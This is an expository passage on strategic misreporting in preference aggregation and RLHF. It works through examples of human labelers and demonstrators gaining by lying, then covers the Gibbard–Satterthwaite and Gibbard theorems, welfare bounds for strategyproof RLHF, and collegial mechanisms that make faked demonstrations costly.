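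Finding ε for a given rule requires finding the most profitable lie. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that this search can fail in auctions run by neural networks. Designers use a computer to search for profitable lies during training, and if a weak search misses the best ones, the auction looks safer than it is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits the gain from misreporting only in equilibrium. Under its method, if each group cares only about how often the model gives its favourite answer, every group names its favourite honestly, whatever the others do.

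### Exaggerating when the machine averages

Suppose a machine sets the temperature of a shared room to the average of what three people ask for. They want 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If all three are honest, they get 21. But the third person can get exactly 25 by asking for 37, because the average of 18, 20 and 37 is 25. The room is then four degrees closer to what she wants and four degrees further from what each of the others wants.

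With $N$ people, the request that moves the average to a target $t$ is $N \times t$ minus the sum of everyone else's requests. Here, the third person can move the average to 25 by asking for $3 \times 25 - 38 = 37$. The others can use the same formula. Once the third person asks for 37, the first can bring the room to 18 by asking for $3 \times 18 - 57 = -3$. If there are no limits on requests, this never settles, because anyone unhappy with the average can move it exactly where she wants.

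Limits on the dial stop the escalation, but they also affect the final temperature. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, the first person asks for 10 and the third for 30, so the second can get the 20 she wants by asking for it honestly. If the dial runs from 15 to 35, the first two both ask for 15, the third asks for 35, and the room settles at 21.7 degrees.

Fickinger and colleagues derived the same formula for machines that learn from demonstrations, in a second paper on multi-principal assistance games from December 2020. Their machine pools everyone's demonstrations and treats them as the work of one slightly erratic person. It then looks for the weights that make the pooled demonstrations most probable. What matters about a demonstration is its feature totals, such as the number of steps the demonstrator spent beside a river. At the best-fitting weights,

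$$\text{expected features of the learned policy} = \frac{\phi(\tau_1) + \dots + \phi(\tau_N)}{N},$$

where $\phi(\tau_i)$ is the list of feature totals in person $i$'s demonstration. Methods with this property are called *feature-matching*. Since the machine takes an average, the thermostat trick works here too. Let $\phi_i^*$ be the features person $i$ would get from a machine that served only her. Her best demonstration has totals as close as possible to

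$$N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j).$$

If she wants the robot to spend 25 steps by the river, and two other people demonstrate 18 and 20, she should demonstrate 37. Like the ends of the dial, physical limits may stop her from hitting the target exactly, because she can't be in two places at once or take more steps than the demonstration allows.

Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration without searching through all the possible paths, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Instead, it chooses how often the demonstrator should be in each place and take each action at each moment, given that she can only leave a place as often as she arrives there. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the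 problem's size. When they tried it on a small grid, the computation took very little time. However, the demonstrator has to know what the others demonstrated.

In a July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues tested whether a person could gain by misleading a robot that learns from demonstrations. They simulated a grid of 5 by 6 squares, described by three features, with 40 time steps. Two simulated people gave one demonstration each, and the robot fitted a single reward function to both and acted on it. The second person's weights were (0.9, 1, 0), so she liked the first two features almost equally and got nothing from the third. Her payoff included what she collected during her own demonstration as well as what the robot later did for her. When the first person wanted only the third feature, the second person did better with a misleading path than with an honest one. When the first person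 wanted only the first feature, the second person did best by being honest.

This is probably because she valued the first feature nearly as much as her favourite, so a robot that leaned toward the other person's taste still served her well. Two pairings are too few to show how often disagreement is mild enough for honesty to work better than misreporting. The program was also approximate, because it aimed at the features she wanted without predicting exactly what the robot would learn from her path.

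### Inventing a dislike

The person who asks for 37 degrees exaggerates a preference she really has. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which a labeler gains by inventing an opinion about something that doesn't matter to him. Suppose two features, detail and humour, describe a chatbot's answers. The first labeler cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and the second only about humour, with weights (0, 1). Answer $a$ has features (1/2, 1/2). Answer $b$ has (3/4, 0), so it is more detailed but has no humour.

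The machine uses an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare. It estimates each labeler's weights separately and picks the answer with the highest total reward, with some caution where data are scarce. The example assumes unlimited data, so the caution has no effect. If both labelers are honest, $a$ is worth 1/2 to each of them, for a total of 1, while the total for $b$ is only 3/4, so the machine picks $a$.

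Now the first labeler answers as if his weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike humour as much as he likes detail. The machine concludes that $a$ is worth 0 to him and $b$ 3/4. The totals it sees are 1/2 for $a$ and 3/4 for $b$, so it switches to $b$. He gains 1/4 and the second labeler loses 1/2. She can respond by doubling her own weight on humour, and he can respond in turn:

| First labeler reports | Second labeler reports | Machine picks | First gets | Second gets | True total |
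|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 1) | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| (1, −1) | (0, 2) | a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | (0, 2) | b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If he reports $(1, -c)$ and she reports $(0, y)$, the machine picks $a$ only when $y$ exceeds $c$ by more than 1/2, so whoever reports last can win. Capping the weights ends this race, but the machine still doesn't learn their true preferences. If each weight must lie between −10 and 10, his strongest report is (10, −10) and hers is (−10, 10), which add up to zero. Both answers then score the same, so the machine has no basis for choosing between them. The reports no longer show that she has 1/2 at stake and he has only 1/4.

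A machine that maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler has the same weakness, as Kleine Buening and colleagues show for a method called MaxMin-RLHF. They keep the two answers and change the second labeler's weights to (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, $a$ gives each labeler 1/2, while $b$ gives the first 3/4 and the second 3/8, so the machine picks $a$. If the first labeler again reports (1, −1), he appears to get nothing from $a$, so the machine picks $b$. His true reward rises to 3/4, and the second labeler's falls to 3/8. The misreport defeats the designer's aim of protecting the worst-off labeler, but it also raises the sum of true rewards from 1 to 9/8, which someone who wanted to maximize the total might welcome.

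In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can destroy nearly all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare would otherwise deliver. A numerical example of the construction used in the proof has eleven labelers, each with a weight vector of length at most 1. Ten give the first feature a weight of 0.1 and care about nothing else. The eleventh gives the second feature a weight of 1. Nobody cares about the third feature.

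| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Third feature | True total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 |
| b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 | 0.01 |

With honest reports, the machine picks $a$ and the eleventh labeler gets nothing. He can't exaggerate how much he values the second feature, since his weight on it is already at the limit. So he claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1. Answer $b$ then appears to be worth 0.99995, slightly more than $a$, and the machine picks it. He gains 0.01, and the other ten lose all the value they got from $a$. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number can make the remaining welfare as small as one likes.

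The paper defines welfare as the average of labelers' rewards, but its proof uses the sum. With the average, welfare in the example falls from about 0.09 to 0.001. That is still a 99% loss, but the loss per person is much smaller than the stated result suggests. It must also shrink as the group grows. One capped report can change an answer's total score by only a limited amount, so the total loss is bounded, and the average divides it among more people. The percentage loss in the example is so large because the other ten labelers care very little. If each had given the first feature a weight of 1, answer $a$ would have scored about 10 and the lie would have failed.

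### Ranking a rival last

RLHF on pooled comparisons ranks options by their Borda count, as the previous section explained, and this gives people another way to gain. In the same group of five, three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. If A's three supporters move B to last place and report A, C, B, then A wins, because it keeps its 6 points while B drops to 4 and C rises only to 5. Voting theorists call this tactic *burying*. In RLHF, A's supporters would do this by choosing C whenever they compare it with B. Two of them would be enough, while one alone would produce a tie between A and B.

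The two people who like B best lose from this, but whether the group as a whole loses depends on how strongly everyone feels. In the earlier example, A was worth 1 to each of its supporters and B was worth 0.2 to them. The three gain 0.8 each, the two lose 1 each, and the total rises from 2.6 to 3, so the lie happens to correct the Borda count's mistake. If A's supporters had valued B at 0.9, they would have had the same rankings and the same motive to lie, but burying would have lowered the total from 4.7 to 3.

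B's supporters can retaliate. They like A least, so they would rather have C. If they report C, B, A while the others falsely rank B last, C gets 7 points, A 6 and B 2. The machine then picks C, which is nobody's favourite and has a total reward of only 1 under the original numbers. Each group's lie improved its own result when it was told, but together the lies produced the worst outcome.

### Answering close comparisons with false certainty

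A labeler can gain without reversing any of her preferences. In 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, in a standard model of pooled RLHF, she always does better by overstating the strength of all of them. Their model assumes that each labeler contributes the same share of the answers on every question, that users later ask the same mix of questions, and that each question is a choice between two answers. Under these assumptions, each person's expected reward from the trained model is the same as from a lottery that draws a labeler at random for each question and gives the answer she would choose.

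Suppose that a labeler values one answer 0.4 more than another. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler picks it 60% of the time. If she answers as though the difference were ten times as large, she picks it 98% of the time. Whenever the lottery draws her, she is now much more likely to get the answer she prefers. Her expected gain on this question is

$$\text{her share of the answers} \times 0.4 \times (0.98 - 0.60).$$

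If she multiplied the difference by twenty, she would get even closer to 100% but never reach it. A stronger report therefore always does better than a weaker one, so there is no best report.

A labeler who misreports this way misleads the machine even though she always picks the answer she likes better. In the theory, an honest labeler's choices waver, and the wavering shows how much she cares, which this labeler hides. A real labeler told to pick the better answer may do the same without thinking strategically. In the data, her choices look the same as those of someone who exaggerates on purpose or someone who feels strongly.

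When everyone exaggerates, people with strong preferences lose out. Suppose three labelers prefer answer $x$ by 0.2 and two prefer answer $y$ by 3. If they report honestly, the three pick $x$ 55% of the time and the two pick $y$ 95% of the time, so the model gives $y$ in about 65% of cases. If all five always pick the answer they prefer, the model gives $x$ in 60% of cases, although $y$ is worth 5.4 more to the group in total. Exaggerating barely helps the two who prefer $y$, because they already picked it 95% of the time when reporting honestly.

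Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the incentive to misreport fades when preferences are strong on every question. Honest labelers then choose their preferred answer almost every time, and RLHF comes close to holding a separate vote on each question, which is strategyproof in this model. Burying doesn't help there, because a labeler who picks the answer she likes less in any pair lowers her own overall reward. It helps in the Borda example because the machine chooses a single winner from three options, and a false comparison of B with C can decide whether A wins.

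### Does a large pool make one person's gain negligible?

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a person's gain is proportional to her share of the answers. In a pool as large as their chatbot dataset, with 2,387 equal shares, the labeler in the example above would gain about 0.00006 from her false certainty on that question. Even a slight dislike of lying would outweigh this. But a confident answer takes no more effort than a hesitant one, so she has no practical reason to forgo even this tiny gain.

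If a thermostat averages everyone's requests, one person can change the result even in a large group. When 999 people ask for 21 degrees on average, one more person can get 25 by asking for 4,021. A large group is protected from this only if the machine limits what each person can report. Pairwise comparisons have a built-in limit, since nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. A method that estimates each person's weights and adds them up needs an explicit limit.

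When the machine picks a single winner, one person's report usually has no effect but occasionally changes the winner, so it makes more sense to ask how likely a lie is to matter. *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) summarises earlier work on large random electorates, which found that under many common voting rules, the chance that a group of fixed size can profitably misreport is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ voters. For 10,000 voters, that is about 1%, up to a constant factor.

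Larger groups have much better odds. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) describes a threshold that Procaccia and Rosenschein proved for most *scoring rules*, the family of points systems that includes the Borda count. As the electorate grows, a group much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$ almost never has the power to change the result, and a group much larger than $\sqrt{n}$ almost always does. The threshold is $\sqrt{n}$ because chance differences between vote totals are typically about that size. If 10,000 people each toss a coin, for example, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* similarly finds that, in a large random electorate, nearly all such rules are very unlikely to be manipulable by any individual but very likely to be manipulable by some coalition. But these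 random models make close results common. If a population clearly favours one option, that option's lead grows in proportion to the number of voters, and so does the group needed to overturn it.

People who want the same thing can act as a coalition without planning to, because they may each work out that they should exaggerate. Suppose a room is set to the average of 1,000 people's requests, which can range from 10 to 30 degrees. 400 people want 25 degrees and 600 want 18, so honest requests average 20.8. No single person can move that by more than 0.02 degrees. But if everyone in the first group asks for 30 and everyone in the second asks for 10, the room settles at 18. Although the 400 exaggerated too, they are now 7 degrees from what they want instead of 4.2.

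A person's influence depends on how many others judged the same kind of question, so the size of the whole pool can also be misleading. If only three of 2,000 labelers compare answers about dairy farming, each has about a third of the influence on that subject, and as much reason to exaggerate as someone in a pool of three.

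## Can any learning rule make honesty everyone's best strategy?

Averaging requests, adding up rewards, protecting the worst-off person and counting Borda points all give somebody a reason to misreport. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the problem extends far beyond these four rules, at least in voting.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

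Each person submits a ranking of the options, and a rule turns the rankings into a winner. The theorem concerns rules that meet four conditions:

- The rule always picks exactly one winner and never uses chance.
- People may rank the options in any order, without ties.
- At least three options can win, meaning that for each of them some combination of rankings makes it the winner.
- The rule is strategyproof.

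The only rules that meet all four are *dictatorial*, meaning they always follow the preferences of one fixed person. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives the same version, except that it requires every option to be able to win. The theorem does not apply to a majority vote between two options, because that fails the third condition.

Asking people for rewards instead of rankings doesn't help make a rule strategyproof if the rule never uses chance. Suppose two reward functions rank the options in the same order, but reporting one leads to a winner higher in that order than reporting the other. A person whose true reward function leads to the lower-ranked winner would then report the other function. To be strategyproof, the rule can use only the rankings. The theorem therefore also covers rules that ask for numbers, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out in *Truthful Approximations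 to Range Voting* (2013).

### A proof for two people and three options

Ann and Ben have to choose among options a, b and c. Suppose their rule is strategyproof and each option can win.

If Ann and Ben both rank the same option first, such as b, that option wins. Some pair of rankings makes b win. If Ann switches from her ranking in that pair to any ranking with b at the top, b must still win. Otherwise, if she really liked b best, she would do better to submit her old ranking. For the same reason, b still wins if Ben then switches to a ranking with b at the top.

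If Ann and Ben both prefer b to c, then c can't win. Suppose it did, and Ann switched her reported ranking to b, c, a. If b then won, Ann would gain by lying when her true ranking was the original one. If a won, she would gain by lying when her true ranking was b, c, a, because reporting the original ranking would get her c. Neither can happen if honesty is always best, so c still wins. If Ben then makes the same switch, c wins again for the same reason, even though both now put b first, which contradicts the previous step. The same argument works for any other pair of options.

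Suppose Ann ranks them a, b, c and Ben ranks them b, a, c. Both prefer a to c, so the winner is a or b. Suppose it is a. If Ben reports b, c, a instead, c can't win because both still prefer b to it. b can't win either, because Ben would then have gained by lying. So a wins even though Ben's report ranks it last. No other report from Ben can stop a from winning, because if his true ranking were b, c, a, he would gain by making that report. So Ann can get a by putting it first, whatever Ben reports.

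If b had won instead, the same reasoning would show that Ben can always get b. So for any two different options x and y, either Ann can always get x or Ben can always get y. Ann can always get a, so Ben can't always get b or c, because there would be two winners if both used their power. Since Ben can't always get c, Ann can always get b, and since he can't always get b, she can always get c. Ann can therefore get whichever option she wants, which makes her a dictator.

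For larger groups, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* uses *blocking coalitions*, groups with the power to keep an option from winning. The proof shows that under a strategyproof rule, one person has this power over every pair of options.

### Rules that use chance

A designer could let the rule return a lottery over the options, which Gibbard studied in 1977 for rules based on rankings. A person's ranking isn't enough to determine which lottery she prefers. Suppose she values her first choice at 1 and her third at 0. She would prefer a coin flip between them to her second choice if she values the second at 0.1, but not if she values it at 0.9. Gibbard therefore required honesty to give the highest expected reward for *every* reward function that fits the person's ranking.

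More rules pass this test, but each of them picks by lot, with fixed odds, among strategyproof rules of two kinds. A *unilateral* rule depends only on one fixed person's report. A *duple* rule can choose only between two fixed options. A *random dictatorship*, which draws one person by lot and picks her favourite option, is a mixture of unilateral rules. Drawing two options by lot and holding a majority vote between them is a mixture of duple rules. A unilateral rule doesn't have to be dictatorial. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give the example of a coin flip between one person's two favourite options, where she can't do better than to name them correctly.

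Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, notes that if the rule must also treat everyone equally and choose any option that everyone ranks first, only random dictatorship with equal odds remains. But no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both strategyproof and efficient, as *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows. Labelers' rankings probably contain many ties, since a person may not care about some differences between answers.

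In 1978, Gibbard extended the theorem to procedures in which people don't submit rankings. Each person instead chooses from a finite list of actions of any kind, and the actions together determine a lottery over outcomes. Gibbard called such a procedure *straightforward* if everyone has a dominant strategy whatever her preferences are, and he showed that straightforward procedures are also mixtures of unilateral and duple procedures.

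### Demonstrations as votes

A person who shows a robot what to do doesn't submit a ranking, so Fickinger and colleagues use the 1978 theorem. With finitely many places, actions and time steps, a person can demonstrate only finitely many paths, and the researchers treat each path as a possible vote. The learning method takes one path from each person and returns a lottery over the paths the robot might follow, so it is a procedure of the kind Gibbard studied. They conclude that a learning method in which everyone has a dominant strategy must be a mixture of methods that allow only two robot paths and methods in which one person chooses from a fixed set of lotteries.

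The result applies only to *versatile* demonstrations, those that remain dominant when a person's rewards change slightly in any direction. It also requires that people care mainly about what the robot does later. In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues state the version without randomness only for cases where the reward from the demonstration itself has a small enough weight. When demonstrations matter more to the people who give them, honesty may again be the best strategy, which is the idea behind collegial mechanisms.

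Gibbard's theorem also assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order, and rewards that add up over time can rule out some of these orders. Suppose a robot works for two hours and spends each hour in the garden or the kitchen. Two people each demonstrate one of the jobs. If they agree, the robot does that job for both hours, and if they disagree, it spends an hour on each. Someone who prefers the garden ranks an hour of each job between two hours in the garden and two hours in the kitchen, so demonstrating the garden is a dominant strategy for her. This rule has three outcomes and no dictator, and it doesn't use chance, so the theorem doesn't hold for every learning problem with additive rewards. It does hold when the robot makes a single choice among three or more options that people may value in any way, because this is an ordinary vote.

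### From an election to a learning problem

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the voting theorems to calculate how much welfare a strategyproof form of RLHF must give up. They claim that with $k$ labelers, no such method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable social welfare, no matter how much data it uses. With a hundred labelers, the guarantee is at most 1%.

The proof turns any election into a learning problem. Each voter becomes a labeler and each option becomes an answer the machine can give. Every answer has a feature of its own, so a labeler's weights can give it any reward. The proof then assigns rewards according to rank. With four options, they might be:

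| Place in the labeler's ranking | Reward |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second | 0.999 |
| Third | 0.001 |
| Fourth | 0 |

The learning method picks an answer, and the corresponding option wins the election. If a voter could gain by submitting a false ranking, a labeler could gain by reporting the weights that correspond to that ranking. So a strategyproof learning method yields a strategyproof voting rule.

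Assume for now that the method doesn't use chance. If honesty is everyone's best strategy, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the voting rule has a dictator or can produce at most two winners. Suppose one of ten labelers is a dictator who ranks answer a first and b second, while the other nine rank b first and a last. The method picks a, worth 1 in total, although b is worth 9.999. If only two answers can win, all the labelers may rank those two third and fourth, and the winner's total worth may be close to zero. In both examples, the method achieves no more than about a tenth of the best possible total.

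Random dictatorship achieves $1/k$ if no reward is negative. Let $x^*$ be the best option for the group and $x_i$ the favourite of person $i$. The lottery draws each person with probability $1/k$, and when it draws person $i$, she alone gets $R_i(x_i)$, which is at least $R_i(x^*)$. The others get zero or more. Therefore

$$\text{expected total} \;\ge\; \frac1k\sum_i R_i(x_i) \;\ge\; \frac1k\sum_i R_i(x^*) \;=\; \frac1k\times\text{best total}.$$

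The guarantee fails when rewards can be negative. Suppose each of two people has a favourite option worth 1 to her and −10 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.5 to each. Random dictatorship then yields a total of −9, while the compromise yields 1. The linear rewards in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model can be negative, so in general even $1/k$ may not be achievable.

### Does the bound hold for lotteries?

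The case with chance matters even for a learning method without a lottery. In the Bradley-Terry model, an honest labeler's answers are partly random, so the machine's choice after a limited number of comparisons is random too.

For this case, Kleine Buening and colleagues have each labeler rank a different private favourite first and the same compromise second. The compromise is worth almost 1 to everyone, so with ten labelers its total is almost 10, compared with about 1 for any of the favourites. A dictatorial rule never chooses the compromise. A duple rule might, so the proof includes a large number of answers that could be the compromise, say 1,000. Each duple rule covers only two answers, so at least one of the 1,000 wins through duple rules with a probability of at most 0.2%. If that answer is the compromise, the expected total is at most about 1.02, roughly a tenth of the compromise's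 total.

This calculation assumes that every strategyproof lottery is a mixture of dictatorial and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem allows all unilateral rules, not only dictatorial ones. For example, a rule that draws a labeler at random and flips a coin between her two favourite answers is strategyproof and picks the compromise half the time, for an expected total of about 5.5. Rearranging the rankings while keeping the same scale of rewards wouldn't fix the proof. If an answer is among the top two of $n$ of the ten labelers, this rule picks it with probability $n/20$, and its total reward is about $n$. Summing over the answers shows that the rule always achieves at least about 40% of the best total.

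Changing the rewards repairs this part of the argument. Suppose each labeler values 100 answers at almost 1 and the rest at almost nothing. One of her 100 is the compromise, at a random place among them, and nobody else values the other 99. A unilateral rule uses only one labeler's report, which doesn't show which of the 100 the others also value, so it picks the compromise at most 1% of the time. If the answers' names are also random, a duple rule does even worse. The expected total is therefore at most about 1.1 out of 10, and it approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. So the $1/k$ bound holds for lotteries based on rankings.

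But a learning method may also respond to how strongly people prefer one option to another. The construction gives each ranking a single reward function, so the voting rule it produces is strategyproof only for people with those rewards, whereas Gibbard's theorem for rankings requires honesty to be best for every reward function that produces the same ranking.

Lederer shows that this difference matters. One of his rules, applied to five people, picks an option for certain if at least four rank it first, and otherwise follows a random dictatorship. Suppose three people rank b first, one ranks c first, and the fifth values a at 1, b at $v$ and c at 0. If she is honest, she expects $(1+3v)/5$. If she claims to like b best, b wins and she gets $v$. She gains by lying only if $v$ is more than 0.5. The rule is therefore strategyproof for people who strongly prefer their first choice to their second,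 but it isn't one of Gibbard's mixtures.

The rewards in the proof are the opposite, with the first two choices nearly equal. Lederer proves that, for people with such rewards, rules that never choose an option when everyone prefers another can't guarantee an option a noticeably higher probability than the share of people who rank it first. That excludes rules like the one for five people, but the welfare bound depends on how often a rule may pick everyone's second choice, which Lederer's result doesn't limit.

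Gibbard's 1978 theorem covers reports other than rankings, but only if the list of possible reports is finite. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen explain that his proof depends on this, and that in 2013 nobody had a full description of strategyproof lotteries based on numerical rewards. They also found that using numerical rewards can improve what a rule guarantees. With three options, many people and rewards from 0 to 1 for each person, no strategyproof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 64.1% of the highest possible total reward, while a strategyproof rule that uses the numbers of one randomly chosen person guarantees more than 66%. For all strategyproof rules, including those that combine several people's numbers, they prove only that none can guarantee 94%.

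So the $1/k$ bound holds for methods whose result doesn't depend on chance and for lotteries based on rankings. The proof doesn't cover lotteries that use the strength of several people's preferences, although such lotteries may do no better.

The number of possible answers also matters. A rule that doesn't use chance can fall to $1/k$ of the best total with only four answers, but the argument about lotteries needs a great many. With three answers and the same 0-to-1 rewards, random dictatorship guarantees about half the best total, even in a very large group. This guarantee is of little help to chatbot developers, because their models can produce a vast number of answers.

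### Could a clever machine see through the lies?

Even if a machine corrects for predictable exaggeration, people can get around the correction by exaggerating more. Suppose the shared thermostat of the previous section halves each person's reported distance from 20 degrees before averaging, to correct for people doubling it. The person who wants 25 now asks for 54 instead of 37. The thermostat converts this to 37, and if it correctly converts the other requests to 18 and 20, she still gets 25.

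The *revelation principle* makes this argument general. Suppose a machine gives everyone a dominant strategy, however strange the behaviour it requires. An engineer could put a program in front of the machine that asks each person for her preferences, works out her dominant strategy and carries it out for her. If she lies, the program plays a strategy meant for someone with other preferences, which can't serve her better than her own. Honesty toward the program is therefore dominant, and the results are the same as before. Together, the program and the machine form a strategyproof rule, so the theorems on such rules also limit how much welfare the original machine can deliver.

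This conclusion doesn't hold if people don't have dominant strategies, but then each person has to guess what the others will do. Honesty might still be an equilibrium if people have suitable beliefs about one another. The principle also doesn't apply to evidence that people can't influence, such as records of what they did before anyone planned to train a machine on them.

### How much room for lying do the theorems imply?

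If a rule isn't strategyproof, someone can gain by lying for at least one combination of preferences, but honesty may still be everyone's best choice in many others. Fickinger and colleagues work out how often a person can gain by lying when three people each vote for one of three options and ties are broken at random. She can gain only if the other two vote for her second and third choices, so that an honest vote produces a three-way tie. If her rewards add up to 1, the tie gives her an expected reward of 1/3, while voting for her second choice guarantees that option. So when the others split this way, she gains by lying if her second choice is worth more than 1/3, which is true of one third of all possible reward functions.

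Still, profitable lies aren't confined to a few odd cases. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that if a rule is far from dictatorial and far from having only two possible winners, a random voter who submits a random false ranking has a non-negligible chance of gaining. But that chance may be small in a large electorate.

The theorems also don't imply that people will find the lies that would help them. Which lie would help may depend on reports that a person can't see. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) shows that finding such a lie can also be computationally hard, even under voting rules whose winner is easy to compute. This difficulty doesn't reliably prevent lying, because Fickinger and colleagues could quickly compute the best misleading demonstration for the feature-matching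 robots of the previous section.

### Which assumptions can a remedy drop?

A designer who wants honest reports without a dictator has to give up at least one of the theorems' assumptions. One is that people may have any preferences. If preferences are instead restricted so that some option always beats each of the others in a majority vote, the rule can pick that option. Someone who prefers a different option already supports it against the winner, so she can't make it win by lying. But *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains* (Brandt, Lederer and Tausch, 2023) shows that, with an odd number of voters, if the rule must also handle a sufficiently connected set of further combinations of rankings, the only strategyproof rules that let every option win are random dictatorships.

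The theorems also leave out payments, so a designer could charge people for the effect of their reports on others. People give up nothing to make a report in these models, but a demonstration can take time or reduce the demonstrator's reward, which makes faking it less attractive. Finally, the theorems require honesty to be exactly optimal in every case. A designer could settle for an ε-strategyproof rule with a small ε, or a rule under which honesty is only an equilibrium.

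## Does honesty return when demonstrations have consequences?

A false demonstration can directly leave the person who gives it worse off, unlike a false ballot. Suppose a woman shows a robot what she likes by working in her own garden for a day. If she prefers roses but plants cabbages to influence the robot, she ends up with a garden she likes less. In December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues proposed using this loss to keep people honest. Their robot watches several people do work that benefits them directly, then acts on behalf of the whole group. They call such a method *collegial* if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work.

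In their model, person $i$ chooses her demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big).$$

Here $\tau_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's demonstrations, and $g$ is the learning method, which turns all the demonstrations into a path for the robot, possibly with some randomness. The first term is the reward from her own work, and the second is the reward she expects from the robot. The weight $\beta$ measures how much her own work matters to her compared with what the robot does later. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that measured how reliably people choose.) If $\beta$ is zero, only the robot's path counts, and Gibbard's theorem applies.

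### How high must the stakes be?

Fickinger and colleagues first assume that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. They state, without proof, that everyone has a dominant strategy under every learning method once $\beta$ exceeds $M$.

When the task consists of a single action, any action that is worse for her than her favourite is worth at least 1 less, so she loses at least $\beta$ by faking. The most she can gain is $M$, if faking switches the robot from an action worth 0 to her to one worth $M$. If $\beta$ is larger than $M$, lying can't leave her better off, whatever the others demonstrate. A designer could then hold a simple vote among the demonstrations, with no dictator and any number of possible winners.

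This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, because the theorem assumes that people may rank the outcomes in any order. Here the outcome includes her own day's work, and she always prefers outcomes in which that work went well.

Strictly speaking, the claim fails for someone with two equally good favourites. She can honestly demonstrate either one without losing anything, but which one serves her better may depend on what the others demonstrate. In that case, she has no dominant strategy.

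The bound is also too low for tasks with many steps, because $M$ is the highest reward for one step and the total reward over the robot's whole path can be much higher. Suppose five people each work for ten hours, and the robot then works for ten hours at whichever job most of them did in their first hour, breaking ties at random. One of the five values an hour in the garden at 3, an hour in the kitchen at 2 and an hour in the garage at 0, so $M$ is 3. Let $\beta$ be 4.

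Two of the others start in the kitchen and two in the garage. If she starts in the garden, the robot flips a coin between the kitchen and the garage, which is worth 10 to her on average. If she spends her first hour in the kitchen, the robot spends all ten hours there, which is worth 20. She gains 10 from the robot and loses 1 from her own work, a loss that counts as 4. If all four others started in the garage, she would do better to start in the garden. So she has no dominant strategy, even though $\beta$ exceeds $M$.

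With $T$ steps, a false demonstration still costs at least $\beta$, but the robot's path can be worth up to $TM$. The safe condition is therefore

$$\beta > T \times M,$$

which is 30 in the example. Even this assumes that she can choose her path with certainty. If chance affects how the work turns out, a false move may lower her expected reward by much less than 1, and the threshold rises again.

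### People who are nearly indifferent

Rewards don't have to be whole numbers. For the general case, Fickinger and colleagues define $\gamma$ as the gap between a person's highest reward for an action and her next highest, taking the smallest such gap in the group. Faking a single action then costs at least $\beta\gamma$, so honesty is best if

$$\beta > \frac{M}{\gamma}.$$

(In longer tasks, $M$ again has to become $TM$, and the gap that matters is the one between her best whole path and her second-best. This can be much smaller than $\gamma$, for example if two routes to her favourite spot are almost equally pleasant.)

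The threshold can be very large because one person who barely prefers her favourite action to her second choice determines it for everyone. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and somebody values her top two actions at 0.80 and 0.79, $\beta$ must exceed 100. Among thousands of people, somebody will probably have a much smaller gap. If the options vary continuously, as temperatures do, the gap is zero and no finite $\beta$ is enough.

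*Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) contains a continuous model of this type. People post opinions on several social networks, and a person who believes $\theta$ loses $\frac{c}{2}(x-\theta)^2$ by posting $x$. $c$ differs between networks because she may be a named professional on one and anonymous on another. She also loses $\frac12(y-\theta)^2$ if the overall result is $y$.

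In the shared thermostat example, the person who wanted 25 degrees asked for 37. With these costs, she asks for only about 31.3 if $c$ is 0.1, and about 25.1 if $c$ is 10. The higher cost removes nearly all the exaggeration, but some always remains because a tiny exaggeration costs almost nothing. Fickinger and colleagues think pranksters would not have corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 if it had learned from people's work accounts. The thermostat example partly supports this view.

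A moderate $\beta$ therefore still helps. In a task with one action, faking can benefit a person only if the fake choice's reward to them is within $M/\beta$ of their real favourite's. With rewards from 0 to 1 and a $\beta$ of 10, that gap is at most 0.1. People who still lie therefore give up little themselves, though their lies may greatly affect others.

Fickinger and colleagues measured this effect in the three-person vote of the previous section, where a person can gain by lying only if her honest vote would produce a three-way tie. Call her rewards $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, from best to worst, and let them add up to 1. If she demonstrates her favourite, she gets $\beta u_1$ from her own work and 1/3 on average from the three-way tie. If she demonstrates her second choice, she gets $\beta u_2$ and the robot also picks that option. Lying pays if

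$$(1+\beta)\,u_2 > \beta u_1 + \tfrac13.$$

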